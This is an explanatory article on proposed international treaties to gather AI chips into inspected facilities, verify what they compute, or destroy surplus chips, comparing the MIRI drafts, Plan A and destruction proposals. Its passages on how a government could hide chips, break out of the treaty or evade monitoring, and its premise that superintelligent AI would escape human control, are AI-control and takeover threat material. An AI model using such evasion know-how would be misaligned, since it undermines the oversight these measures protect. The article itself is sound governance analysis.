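# Consolidating AI chips into monitored facilities and verifying their destruction

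## AI chips, data centers and the idea of a consolidation treaty

A consolidation treaty for AI chips is a proposed form of arms control. Member states would report the specialized processors used to train and run AI models, gather them at a limited number of sites open to foreign inspectors and, in some versions, destroy some of them while the inspectors watched. No such treaty exists, but researchers have proposed several, most of them in 2025 and 2026. The proposals differ on the basic question of whether the chips should be moved, left where they are or, in part, destroyed.

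### The hardware

An AI chip, also called an accelerator, is a processor built to do many multiplications and additions in parallel. Training and running an AI model consists mostly of this arithmetic, which an ordinary computer processor can also do, but much more slowly. Examples include NVIDIA's H100, Google's TPU series, Amazon's Trainium and Ascend, from the Chinese company Huawei. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the world's computing capacity from public records, puts the price of an H100 at about $34,000 when it was released in 2022. A chip at full load draws around 1,000 watts, about as much as a microwave oven.

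Few firms can make these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates nearly all of the leading ones, whoever designed them. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the fast memory that goes into each chip, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest features. Huawei is the main exception. US export controls restricted its access to TSMC, so it relies on a separate manufacturing chain, and its chips made up roughly 6% of the total in 2025. This concentration would make future production easier to monitor under a treaty, since inspectors could count new chips at a handful of factories, but it would not help them locate the millions already sold.

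The proposals repeatedly use two measures, FLOP and H100-equivalents. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, and a total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers ("half precision") and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the 8-bit figure. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Comparing chips at 8 bits or at 16 usually makes little difference to the ratio, because halving the length of the numbers roughly doubles the speed. The unit is based on chips' specifications rather than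 their measured performance, though, and it leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal in practice.

Developers of large models use many chips together because one would take too long. A common type of server holds eight H100s. Technicians stack servers in racks and join the racks with fast cabling to form a cluster, which may fill a building or several. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One H100 working at its full rated speed would need nearly 130 years for that. Five thousand of them would need a little over nine days, and longer in practice, because chips don't sustain their rated speed and spend time waiting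 for one another. The cluster needs fast, expensive cabling because each chip works on its own share of the data or the model during training and must keep exchanging corrections to the model, called gradients, with all the others.

Clusters have grown because training runs use more computation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computation used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010. *How AI Chips Are Made*, by Grunewald and Phenicie, cites an estimate that about 40% of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, a third from running them for longer and the rest from better chips.

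### How many chips exist, and who has them

By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes computing capacity of about 5 million H100-equivalents to Google, roughly 25% of the world's total. This implies a global total of about 20 million H100-equivalents, with a wide margin of error.

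That figure is already out of date. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. The capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If additions kept to that pace through 2026, the stock would be about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. This is an extrapolation, but Broadcom's deliveries suggest that it is not absurd. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that the company, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A treaty that came a year later would therefore have to cover more than twice as much hardware, most of it less than two years old.

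In October 2026, Epoch AI concluded from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 had ended up in the US and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch AI's ownership data give China a smaller share, just over 5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, but they exclude smuggled chips and capacity that Chinese firms rent abroad. Estimates of the smuggled chips range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total. Adding that median to the ownership figure raises China's share to a little over 8%, not far from the October figure. By either method, the US and Chinese governments have jurisdiction over most of the world's AI chips, which is one reason the proposals concentrate on them.

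Ownership is also concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the companies that train models often don't own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent the rest from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The total is around 6 million, less than a third of the world's capacity. The rest serves other cloud customers, recommendation systems, advertising and many smaller users. A treaty aimed at frontier AI would therefore cover a lot of hardware that has little to do with frontier AI, and would have to deal separately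 with the chips' owners and the companies that use them.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page, 86 tracked data centers held 44% of the world's AI computing capacity in September 2026. Epoch defines a data center as one or more buildings, generally within 10 kilometers of each other, that share an owner or operator and run AI hardware. The capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was below 100,000 H100-equivalents. The table lists the five largest by computing capacity as of late 2026 and, for comparison, a large Chinese data center described in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026).

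| Site | Chip owner | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |
| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 MW |

Alibaba's Zhangbei site is larger than Horinger. Epoch AI put it at about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, and China may have bigger sites that nobody outside has confirmed. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch's data on AI clusters, treat the Chinese numbers as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. The same caution applies to the 56% of world capacity outside the 86 sites. Some of it is surely in small server rooms, and some in large facilities that Epoch has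 not yet covered.

### What the treaty is for and how it would proceed

MIRI's researchers want a treaty because they expect that AI far more capable than humans, if built with methods like today's, would probably escape human control and could cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues add that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and that a halt in development would also appeal to people who worry about AI-assisted weapons, mass unemployment or a destabilized nuclear balance. They doubt that one country could do this alone, because if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They also concede that the political will for an agreement is lacking.

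A consolidation treaty would focus on chips because they are expensive, specialized physical objects and frontier training takes thousands of them, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model onto a disk. A state that can account for its rivals' chips therefore knows a good deal about what those rivals can train.

Each state would first declare how many AI chips it has, of which types, who owns them and where they are. Inspectors would then visit the sites, count the chips and compare the result with the declaration, so that all parties work from the same baseline. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that such physical inspections could begin immediately if the host government lets the inspectors in.

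Consolidation means bringing the chips under monitoring at a limited number of declared facilities, which are sites that a state has reported to the other parties and opened to inspection. A few dozen chips in a university basement would be trucked to one of these facilities. The chips at Colossus 2 might be able to stay where they are if that site is declared.

Cameras and repeat visits can establish that no chip leaves a monitored facility. It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, particularly whether they are running a finished model for its users (inference) or training a new one. In one scheme that Scher and Thiergart describe, the operator keeps a register of all jobs, and a verifier reruns some of them in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. A cruder method restricts the flow of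 data in and out of small groups of chips, say 128 at a time, so that the connection can carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the gradients of a large training run. Chips that nobody has permission to run could be powered off, sealed and kept in monitored storage. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the technical methods they survey need years of development, though they think that extensive physical access can often substitute for those methods.

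The final step is to destroy surplus chips. Arms-control specialists use the term "elimination" for destroying or permanently disabling an item by a procedure the parties have agreed on. Some proposals leave out this step, and those that include it differ on how much of the stock counts as surplus.

### Some terms from arms control

Verification is any measure that gives one party more confidence that another is following the rules, usually by detecting violations. The oldest methods don't require the other side's permission. States check each other's compliance with their own satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensors, which are called national technical means, a phrase from the US–Soviet agreements of 1972. Civilian researchers do similar work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find large data centers through company announcements, news reports and satellite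 images, then estimate their power and computing capacity from commercial imagery and permits. Such methods work well for finding a gigawatt campus with rows of cooling equipment, but they reveal much less about a small site or about what any site is computing.

On-site inspections let foreign officials count chips and check seals and records inside a facility. Routine inspections cover the sites a state has declared. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected undeclared site at another party's request, needed because a state that cheats would presumably keep its hidden chips somewhere else. Even where challenge inspections are allowed, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers, because hidden sites may be difficult to detect and advances in distributed training increasingly let many separate data centers work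 as one.

Breakout means leaving an agreement's limits, openly or secretly, and reaching the forbidden goal before others can respond. With AI chips, breakout could be quick. The MIRI draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A million H100-equivalents could perform that many operations in about 17 minutes at full rated speed, or in under three hours at a tenth of that speed. Developing a new frontier model would take far longer, because it also requires preparing data, running experiments and designing the training run. But a government that controlled a site of this size would no longer be limited by computing power.

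Much of the disagreement among the proposals is about this danger. Some, including the MIRI draft and AI 2040 Plan A, would gather the chips into monitored sites and keep using them for permitted work. Plan A would license data centers that the other side may audit. Others would destroy a share of the chips under observation, so that a government that later broke the agreement would have less to seize. A third group would leave the chips in their current data centers and inspect and monitor them there.

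## The case for moving chips into monitored sites and keeping them in use

People who want to keep the chips running worry about superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Training larger models and inventing better training methods bring it closer, but answering customers' questions with an existing model does not. If inspectors can tell these activities apart, a treaty can forbid the dangerous ones and allow the others. This would also spare the many chip owners who have little to do with frontier AI.

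Two groups have worked out this position in detail. MIRI's technical governance team would monitor chips, possibly for decades, so that nobody can train a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would monitor them so that the United States and China can approach superintelligence slowly, with each able to see what the other is doing.

### From a compute cap to a consolidation rule

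An early draft treaty from 2023 proposed a global cap on the computation used to develop AI. It would have banned systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and required states to regulate those above 10²¹ FLOP. States would have reported the amounts and locations of their large concentrations of advanced hardware and accepted verification at the facilities they declared. The treaty would have taken effect once two states had ratified it, so the United States and China could have started it alone. But it did not require anyone to move chips, and it left the rules for outside investigators to be negotiated later.

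In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book defending the fear of extinction behind MIRI's proposals. Its accompanying treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, kept the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and added rules about where the hardware may be. The draft states that its writers are not policymakers and that many of its numbers are best guesses. It would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to run the inspections. A state planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give the agency its training code beforehand, and could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days. Smaller runs would need no approval. Further training of an existing model would have a lower cap of 10²³ FLOP, so owners could not keep improving old models indefinitely.

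The MIRI draft agreement of November 2025 keeps the training thresholds and the ban on large groups of chips outside monitored facilities, but changes who is in charge. The book's treaty has an executive council of 15 states with one vote each, and a simple majority can approve a challenge inspection. The United States or China could therefore lose a vote about inspections on its own soil. The November draft's council starts with only the United States and China, and can add members later. Scher and colleagues say this reflects where power lies, and that an agreement with few decision-makers is easier to modify as the technology changes. They also describe a staged version that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures.

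### What Article V requires

Article V, paragraph 1 of the *If Anyone Builds It* treaty requires each state to keep every covered chip cluster in a facility that it has declared to the ISIA and that is subject to the agency's monitoring. A covered cluster is any connected or co-located set of chips above 16 H100-equivalents. Inspectors must have adequate access to these facilities, for example by being able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A state may not spread its chips over so many sites that the agency cannot monitor them all. The paragraph sets no maximum number of sites, but a state must consolidate further if the agency asks.

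States should also try to keep AI chips apart from unrelated computers, because mixing them makes it harder to check what the AI chips are doing. The drafters don't insist on this, and in their notes on the article, published by If Anyone Builds It, they concede that owners often house the two together today and that separating them might cause more trouble than monitoring a mixed data center.

Paragraph 2 lets smaller sets of chips stay outside the declared facilities. Their owners may not combine them into a covered cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for prohibited training. Governments must make reasonable efforts to monitor sales so they notice when someone assembles a new cluster from loose chips. The drafters do not require every owner to register every chip, partly because they expect few loose chips to remain unaccounted for once states have catalogued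 the clusters.

Paragraph 3 requires each state to locate, inventory and consolidate all its covered clusters within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force. A state may not break up a cluster to escape the rule. The drafters expect governments to find the large data centers within days or weeks, but think consolidation could take longer because the receiving sites may need more capacity. They also describe a staged alternative in which states would declare and centralize every data center above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and every one above 10,000 in the next 30. This would give inspectors time to build capacity, but it would also give a cheating government more time to hide its smaller sites.

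Under paragraph 4, ISIA staff would work alongside national authorities during this process. They would inspect sites, check inventories against documents and accompany officials when chips move, and they could demand chain-of-custody records for the transfers. Paragraph 5 adds a register of the clusters, which each state must update every 90 days. The article also sets rules for later transfers and for destroying chips.

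Consolidation would disrupt most big owners less than the name suggests. The *If Anyone Builds It* notes allow a large data center to stay where it is, under private ownership, if it accepts monitoring by its own government and the ISIA. It could then do non-AI work or permitted AI work such as running old models. The chips that would move are those in small clusters. For example, an owner with 100 H100s in an office building might have to send them to a larger data center and use them over the internet. The notes describe this as not very onerous, since cloud customers already work this way. That seems right for a firm that runs ordinary commercial software, but a hospital or a defense contractor may have bought its own servers to keep its data in the building.

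How much hardware would have to move depends on the size threshold between large and small sites, which the notes don't specify. The large data centers that Epoch AI tracks hold a little under half of the world's capacity, and presumably all of them could become declared facilities without moving any hardware.

### Why inspectors need to reach the chips

*If Anyone Builds It* says that centralizing chips might be unnecessary if there were another way to monitor them, but that today there is no feasible alternative short of destroying the existing stock. Current chips have few security features that an outsider could rely on, so a rival government can't reliably check from a distance what an H100 is computing.

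Engineers may eventually change this with methods such as remote attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed report of the software it is running. Scher and colleagues argue that such methods are at an early stage and would probably fail anyway if nobody knew where the chips were. For instance, if the monitoring software came as a firmware update, the owner of a hidden chip could decline to install it.

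The timetable in the notes to If Anyone Builds It comes from a 2024 report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Against a competent government that might secretly try to break the mechanisms but would face serious consequences if caught, the report estimated that an ideal solution would take two to five years to develop, and a less secure but perhaps workable one only months. The drafters saw no significant progress over the following year, so they still counted two to five years from 2025. Factories would then have to produce chips with the new features, or technicians would have to retrofit old ones. The drafters think a retrofit could take one to two years if inspectors are already tracking the chips.

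Adding these figures gives roughly three to seven years before a treaty could safely let chips leave the declared sites. By the drafters' account, consolidation is therefore a temporary measure for hardware that was never designed to be inspected, and it is most important at the start of a treaty. The retrofit also depends on consolidation, because technicians can only modify chips that have been located.

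Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors could not simply monitor the factories and ignore existing chips, even if the world's stock more than doubles in a year, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the total. One percent of the stock at the end of 2025 was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At full rated speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in under an hour and a half, however many monitored chips the world added.

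They also reject voluntary reporting. Some owners would refuse, and even if nearly all of them cooperated, the US and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips. Physical inspection is supposed to give each government evidence that doesn't depend on the other's good faith. They want inspections to start soon because they think large, secret, state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet, but that governments may build some once they recognize what superintelligence would mean for them.

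### Plan A and its whitesites

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents a different plan for monitored chips as a year-by-year story, with supplements on the technical details. The group is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in human extinction or a permanent concentration of power. The new scenario, called Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act in time, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The scenario assumes that the United States makes good decisions, but that every other state follows its own interests and cheats when it would benefit.

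Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, summarizes the agreement in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They tell the few firms that design and make the chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each country sends auditors to check the other's shipments. Alexander calls this easy because all the firms are in the United States, China or client states "kept on very short leashes". This assumes Taiwan would let Chinese auditors into TSMC's factories at Washington's request.

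The governments then locate existing chips, using customer records to find those outside the giant data centers. The plan's designers expect them to find 98.5% of all chips. The chips they find go to licensed data centers called whitesites, where the other side's auditors install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has tampered with it. This lets each government see whether the other is training something forbidden. Auditors at the chip factories make sure that new chips go to whitesites too.

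The equipment doesn't exist yet. Alexander, who discloses that he has recommended grants to organizations developing it, expects it to take one or two years to get ready, though Scher and Thiergart expected most technical verification methods to take several years. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, plus perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data center (80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026). If he is roughly right, money is unlikely to be the obstacle, since replacing the world's chips at the H100's original price would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

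Plan A has no world regulator. Each country regulates its own companies, the other countries verify what those companies do, and a group of participating states called the Consortium agrees on common limits. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for reaching these agreements. In an episode set in 2031, American and Chinese regulators disagree about whether to ban a new training method, and the two presidents settle the dispute with threats and bargaining over the phone. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, that they would welcome a better proposal, and that even loosely organized bargaining with full information would be better than the current situation. The reply is fair, but a government deciding whether to expose its data centers to a rival would probably want to know how disputes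 will be resolved, and the book's treaty, whatever its other problems, at least has voting rules.

Plan A deals with breakout by making new chips easy to destroy. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States would build new data centers in places within China's reach, such as Mongolia, and China would build in places such as Canada, so that each could destroy the other's data centers without killing people or attacking its homeland. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson describes a further safeguard in which American chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted "continue" messages from China, and vice versa. The plan's designers call this mutually assured compute destruction.

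Each country would also keep some chips in cold storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. Davidson reports that in the scenario's 2040, the United States has 35% of the active capacity and China has 20%, while the United States has 80% of the stored capacity and China has 8%. If the agreement collapsed and both sides carried out their threats, the American advantage would return from less than two to one to ten to one. This insures Washington against having helped a rival catch up and gives Beijing a reason to preserve the deal.

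### What each plan is for

Scher and colleagues at MIRI want to halt advanced AI development and keep the restrictions until superintelligence no longer looks catastrophically dangerous. They suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) having a years-long record of solving its problems. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. Leaders could end the halt early if they needed less time.

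The AI Futures Project thinks that a long halt would fail. Astral Codex Ten cites the record of arms control, including New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. The designers also expect that a hidden project using the missing 1.5% of the chips could become dangerous after a little more than a decade, and that better hardware and algorithms would eventually make dangerous training possible for a university. They therefore want companies to train steadily more capable models in the early 2030s, under a ceiling that rises at the same rate in both countries, and then pause around the level of the best human experts. For about ten years those AIs would work on alignment inside data centers built to contain them. If they hadn't solved it by then, the pause could continue.

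These aims lead to very different rules for the same monitored chips. Under the MIRI draft, chips may run existing models and be used for approved training below 10²⁴ FLOP, and specialized systems such as self-driving cars could get exemptions. Even these limited uses would be very valuable if Kokotajlo is right that AI frozen at its present abilities would still transform the economy over about 20 years, as much as the internet did. Under Plan A, the chips may train models much more capable than today's, and companies may sell those models, as long as the training stays under the common ceiling.

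The plans also treat algorithmic research in opposite ways. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes AI more capable in general, because the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year. After three more years at that rate, a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what now takes about 27 times as much, and a treaty covering only chips and FLOP would become useless. Plan A would require companies to publish their research, because its designers think open methods are easier to check and secrecy would concentrate power. They accept that a covert project could read the publications too. They would therefore let computing capacity grow while the Consortium restrains algorithmic progress, since hidden projects can't copy a data center the way they can copy an idea.

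Plan A would also allow more intrusive monitoring of ordinary chip use. Kokotajlo says that the publication rules would apply to research clusters and that data centers serving customers would remain private. But *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that the verification scheme lets governments read the traffic of nearly all the chips that serve users, through taps on the optical cables. According to the paper, only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide would come with a guarantee that operators store no records of users' requests, and the rest would have weaker guarantees or none. The scenario's author answered that the plan would still work with a much larger private share. The problem may therefore be with the current version of the plan and not with monitored sites in general, but the default level of privacy still matters because so much business would pass through these machines.

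The most serious objection to Plan A concerns the growth in computing capacity that it encourages. Davidson calculates from the plan's own supplements that the world's stock would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and a further hundredfold by 2040. The designers estimate that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times faster. If the agreement failed in 2033, the explosion would go 25 times faster than without the deal. In 2040 it would go about 600 times faster, so what might have taken a year could take a day. Mutual destruction of data centers is supposed to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that a government would destroy its rival's chips knowing it would lose its own in return. He would begin by freezing the hardware and letting software improve slowly, because adding chips later is easier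 than persuading people to scrap them. In the follow-up post *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project says that a version limiting mainly the hardware would be easier to enforce than the published one.

The MIRI draft has a milder form of this problem, since it also leaves existing chips in working order. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a state that broke the agreement might be able to move quickly toward superintelligence, whereas it might need a decade or more to rebuild if the world had decommissioned its chips and chip factories. They chose the permissive version as a compromise between safety and what governments might accept, and they are optimistic that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the rules would be enough. But enforcement would have to be very fast, because a single large site could quickly exceed the draft's limit on a training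 run.

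## The case for destroying surplus chips rather than storing or using them

Destroyed chips need no further inspections, and a government that later breaks the treaty can't use them. Supporters of destruction think these advantages can outweigh the loss of useful hardware. Their proposals range from cutting each side's stock proportionally to dismantling the whole AI chip industry.

### A proportional cut

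Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes the simplest version, in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reaches some level of capability. He is responding to the common complaint that nobody could enforce a deal between the two countries to slow AI, and he argues that a deal like this one would be easy to enforce. Inspectors can watch a machine grind up a chip, but they can't easily tell whether a running chip is answering customers' questions or testing a better training method. Greenblatt leaves both the fraction and the level of capability open, so negotiators would still need a test for deciding when to act. He also refers readers to a related post, "Cull the GPUs" (GPUs are the type of chip that NVIDIA sells for AI), which he credits only to "Daniel".

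Checking how a chip is used takes much more work than verifying that it was destroyed, because inspectors have to audit logs, rerun jobs or classify workloads. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research also warns that monitoring large data centers gives cheaters a reason to spread training across many small ones.

Destruction also has an advantage if running models, and not only training them, becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues concentrate on training partly because the models of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to advance superintelligence research just by running. They warn that if models become more capable before a treaty begins, it may become much harder, or even impossible, to check that owners use their chips only for permitted purposes. A data center could then do AI research without training any models. Destroying chips would slow this research along with all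 other AI work, and inspectors wouldn't need to decide which jobs were harmful.

The Plan A designers estimated how much computing capacity speeds up an intelligence explosion. If their estimate also holds in reverse, destroying 90% of the chips would make the explosion take five times as long, and destroying half would make it take only about 1.6 times as long. A proportional cut would therefore slow AI development but not stop it. If the world destroyed half of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, the rest could still perform 10²⁴ operations in about 40 seconds at full rated speed.

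Factories could also undo the cut quickly. If chipmakers kept increasing their output at the pace of recent years, they would replace half of the world's stock in about five months. To gain more time, the two countries would have to limit production or keep destroying chips. Either would require some of the monitoring that Greenblatt hoped to avoid, though counting new chips at a few factories is much easier than checking what millions of chips are computing.

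The proposal also assumes that each country knows roughly how many chips the other has. Greenblatt thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate the number to within 5%, because ordinary business records exist and he doesn't expect anyone to start hiding chips until fairly late. He considers that accurate enough for a minimal version of the deal. Deeper cuts would need a more accurate estimate, since any chips the agencies missed would be a larger share of those remaining.

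### Dismantling the industry

David Krueger, an AI researcher, goes much further in *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), proposing to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them under an international commitment that countries can verify. Governments could buy out the companies and pay people to hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps at a large markup. He thinks consumers would lose little besides AI if the world reversed a decade of progress in this hardware, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently.

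Krueger presents destroying AI chips as a way to avoid both mass surveillance and war. If dangerous AI gradually became cheaper to build, he expects governments would watch their citizens more and more closely. If a disaster caught them unprepared, they might bomb one another's data centers. Destroying the chips would make both less likely, though governments might have to keep track of people who had worked in the industry in case they secretly rebuilt it. He also says the plan becomes less effective with time, because chipmaking technology spreads, more chips enter circulation and models improve. Any effort would miss some chips, and better models would make those chips more dangerous.

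One reader asked whether Krueger meant to close TSMC entirely, which would be hard to reconcile with continuing to make phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues point out that some of the manufacturing processes used for AI chips also produce smartphone chips. Inspectors can easily tell the finished products apart, so a treaty could stop AI chip production without closing the factories. But a factory that stayed open could resume making AI chips much sooner than a country could build a new factory.

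Dismantling would also make hidden chips more valuable. Under Plan A, a secret project with 100,000 chips would be tiny compared with the licensed data centers. If nearly all the other chips were gone, the same project could be one of the most powerful in the world. After ten years of improving its algorithms, it might be close to automating AI research, while other countries were still negotiating how to restart development safely.

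### Why MIRI's draft keeps the chips

Scher and colleagues accept that rebuilding a dismantled industry would be slow and hard to conceal. They add that this protection depends on algorithms not improving, since better ones would let a developer manage with fewer chips. Because they think inspectors can track chips and verify their use, they doubt that the longer warning would justify shutting off all AI chips.

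Keeping the chips also gives states a reason to join that a treaty destroying everyone's chips could not offer. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets members own and manufacture AI chips under supervision but presumptively forbids sales to non-members. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new chips and keeping the old ones. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they had closed or switched to other products.

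The draft provides for destroying individual chips. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, and states may not destroy chips unobserved. Without these rules, an owner could report chips as scrapped and move them to a hidden site. The notes on Article V of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* add that gathering the chips would make them easier to destroy if a state kept violating the treaty. Scher and colleagues changed "destroy" to "disable" in the November draft.

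### Three fates for a surplus chip

Suppose a treaty leaves a country with 100,000 more chips than it needs for approved work. The country could destroy them, power them off and seal them in monitored storage, or find additional permitted work for them. The November draft requires owners to power off chips if inspectors can't be sufficiently sure how they are being used, so storage is its fallback when verification fails. The table compares the options for chips that inspectors have already found.

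| | Destruction | Monitored storage | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | Confirm that the chips are genuine and watch their destruction | Count the chips and check the seals and power supply | Establish what the chips are computing |
| Reversing the decision | Requires new chips | Requires power, cooling and network connections | Requires only a change of workload |
| Economic loss | All of the chip's remaining value | Lost work and loss of value with age | Cost of monitoring and of forbidden work |
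| Inspection burden | Heavy at first, then none | Light but continuous | Heavy and continuous |
| If the treaty collapses | Owners must buy or make replacements | Owners can restart the chips | Owners can start forbidden training almost at once |

The advantages of storing surplus chips rather than destroying them depend on how long storage lasts. AI chips typically have a useful life of only a few years, so an owner who had to seal new chips for five years would lose nearly as much as one who had to destroy them, and the treaty's other members would still have to worry about the chips coming back into use. If governments ended the restrictions after a year, the owner would recover most of the chips' value.

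Being able to restart stored chips can help or harm a treaty. Leaders may agree more readily to a step they can undo. But if both countries have large sealed stocks, each may want to restart its own first when it suspects the other is about to leave. Plan A tries to deter withdrawal by keeping unequal reserves, so that China would face a larger American advantage if the agreement failed. If the surplus chips were destroyed, neither country would have a reserve to restart, although the one with more chip factories would recover sooner.

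Supporters of permitted use think the inspections would be bearable. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's rules with American regulation of drugs such as Xanax. Drug factories and pharmacies register with the government and are inspected, and pharmacies record each sale in a database. A month's supply of Xanax still costs only about $14. The comparison works well for counting and locating chips but less well for monitoring their use, because a data center would have to show what its chips had been computing, while a pharmacy doesn't have to show what a patient did with each pill.

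### How aging changes the value of stored chips

Stored chips lose commercial value because newer ones do the same work more cheaply. *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024), a post by the computer security company Trail of Bits, describes product cycles of about 18 to 24 months, with GPU power doubling in each cycle. At that rate, a four-year-old chip would have between a sixth and a quarter of the power of a new one, and a ten-year-old chip would have about 1% to 3%.

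A stored chip can become nearly worthless to its owner and still be dangerous. If the hardware still worked, it would be as fast after ten years in a warehouse as on the day it went in. It could even be more useful to a secret project than when it was new, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, unless a ban on algorithmic research prevented such improvements.

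The risk of storing chips under seal depends on how many new chips are produced. A warehouse with a million H100-equivalents would have held about 5% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025. If production continued at its recent pace, that share would fall to about 2% a year later, and the owner would gain little by breaking the seals. Under a strict limit on new chips, the warehouse would still hold a significant share.

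The November draft would let its council limit annual production to replacements for aging chips and a modest expansion. Such a limit works only if owners destroy the chips they replace. Otherwise a country with a quota of 1 million chips could replace them all every four years and store the old ones, giving it 1 million stored chips after four years and 2 million after eight. This is probably the strongest practical case for destruction, because it would prevent a large reserve and the owner has already had most of the benefit of the old chips. MIRI also suggests using chips designed solely for running finished models, not merely specialized for it. If engineers could build them, a treaty could require owners to scrap ordinary AI chips as they aged and replace them with these.

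Aging would also affect the United States and China differently. In December 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described NVIDIA's H200, the successor to the H100, as about 30% more powerful than the best Chinese chip. Huawei didn't expect to match it until late 2027. A chip that an American company considered out of date could therefore still be better than anything made in China. The think tank also expected American firms to produce at least 50 times as much computing capacity as Chinese firms in 2026. Unless a treaty also limited production, the United States could replace its destroyed chips much sooner than China could, even if both countries had destroyed the same fraction.

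### Old chips and surplus warheads

Nuclear arms control is the obvious comparison for all these proposals. In the 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared decommissioning a data center with decommissioning nuclear weapons under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union. In both cases, each country wants evidence that the other has done what it promised.

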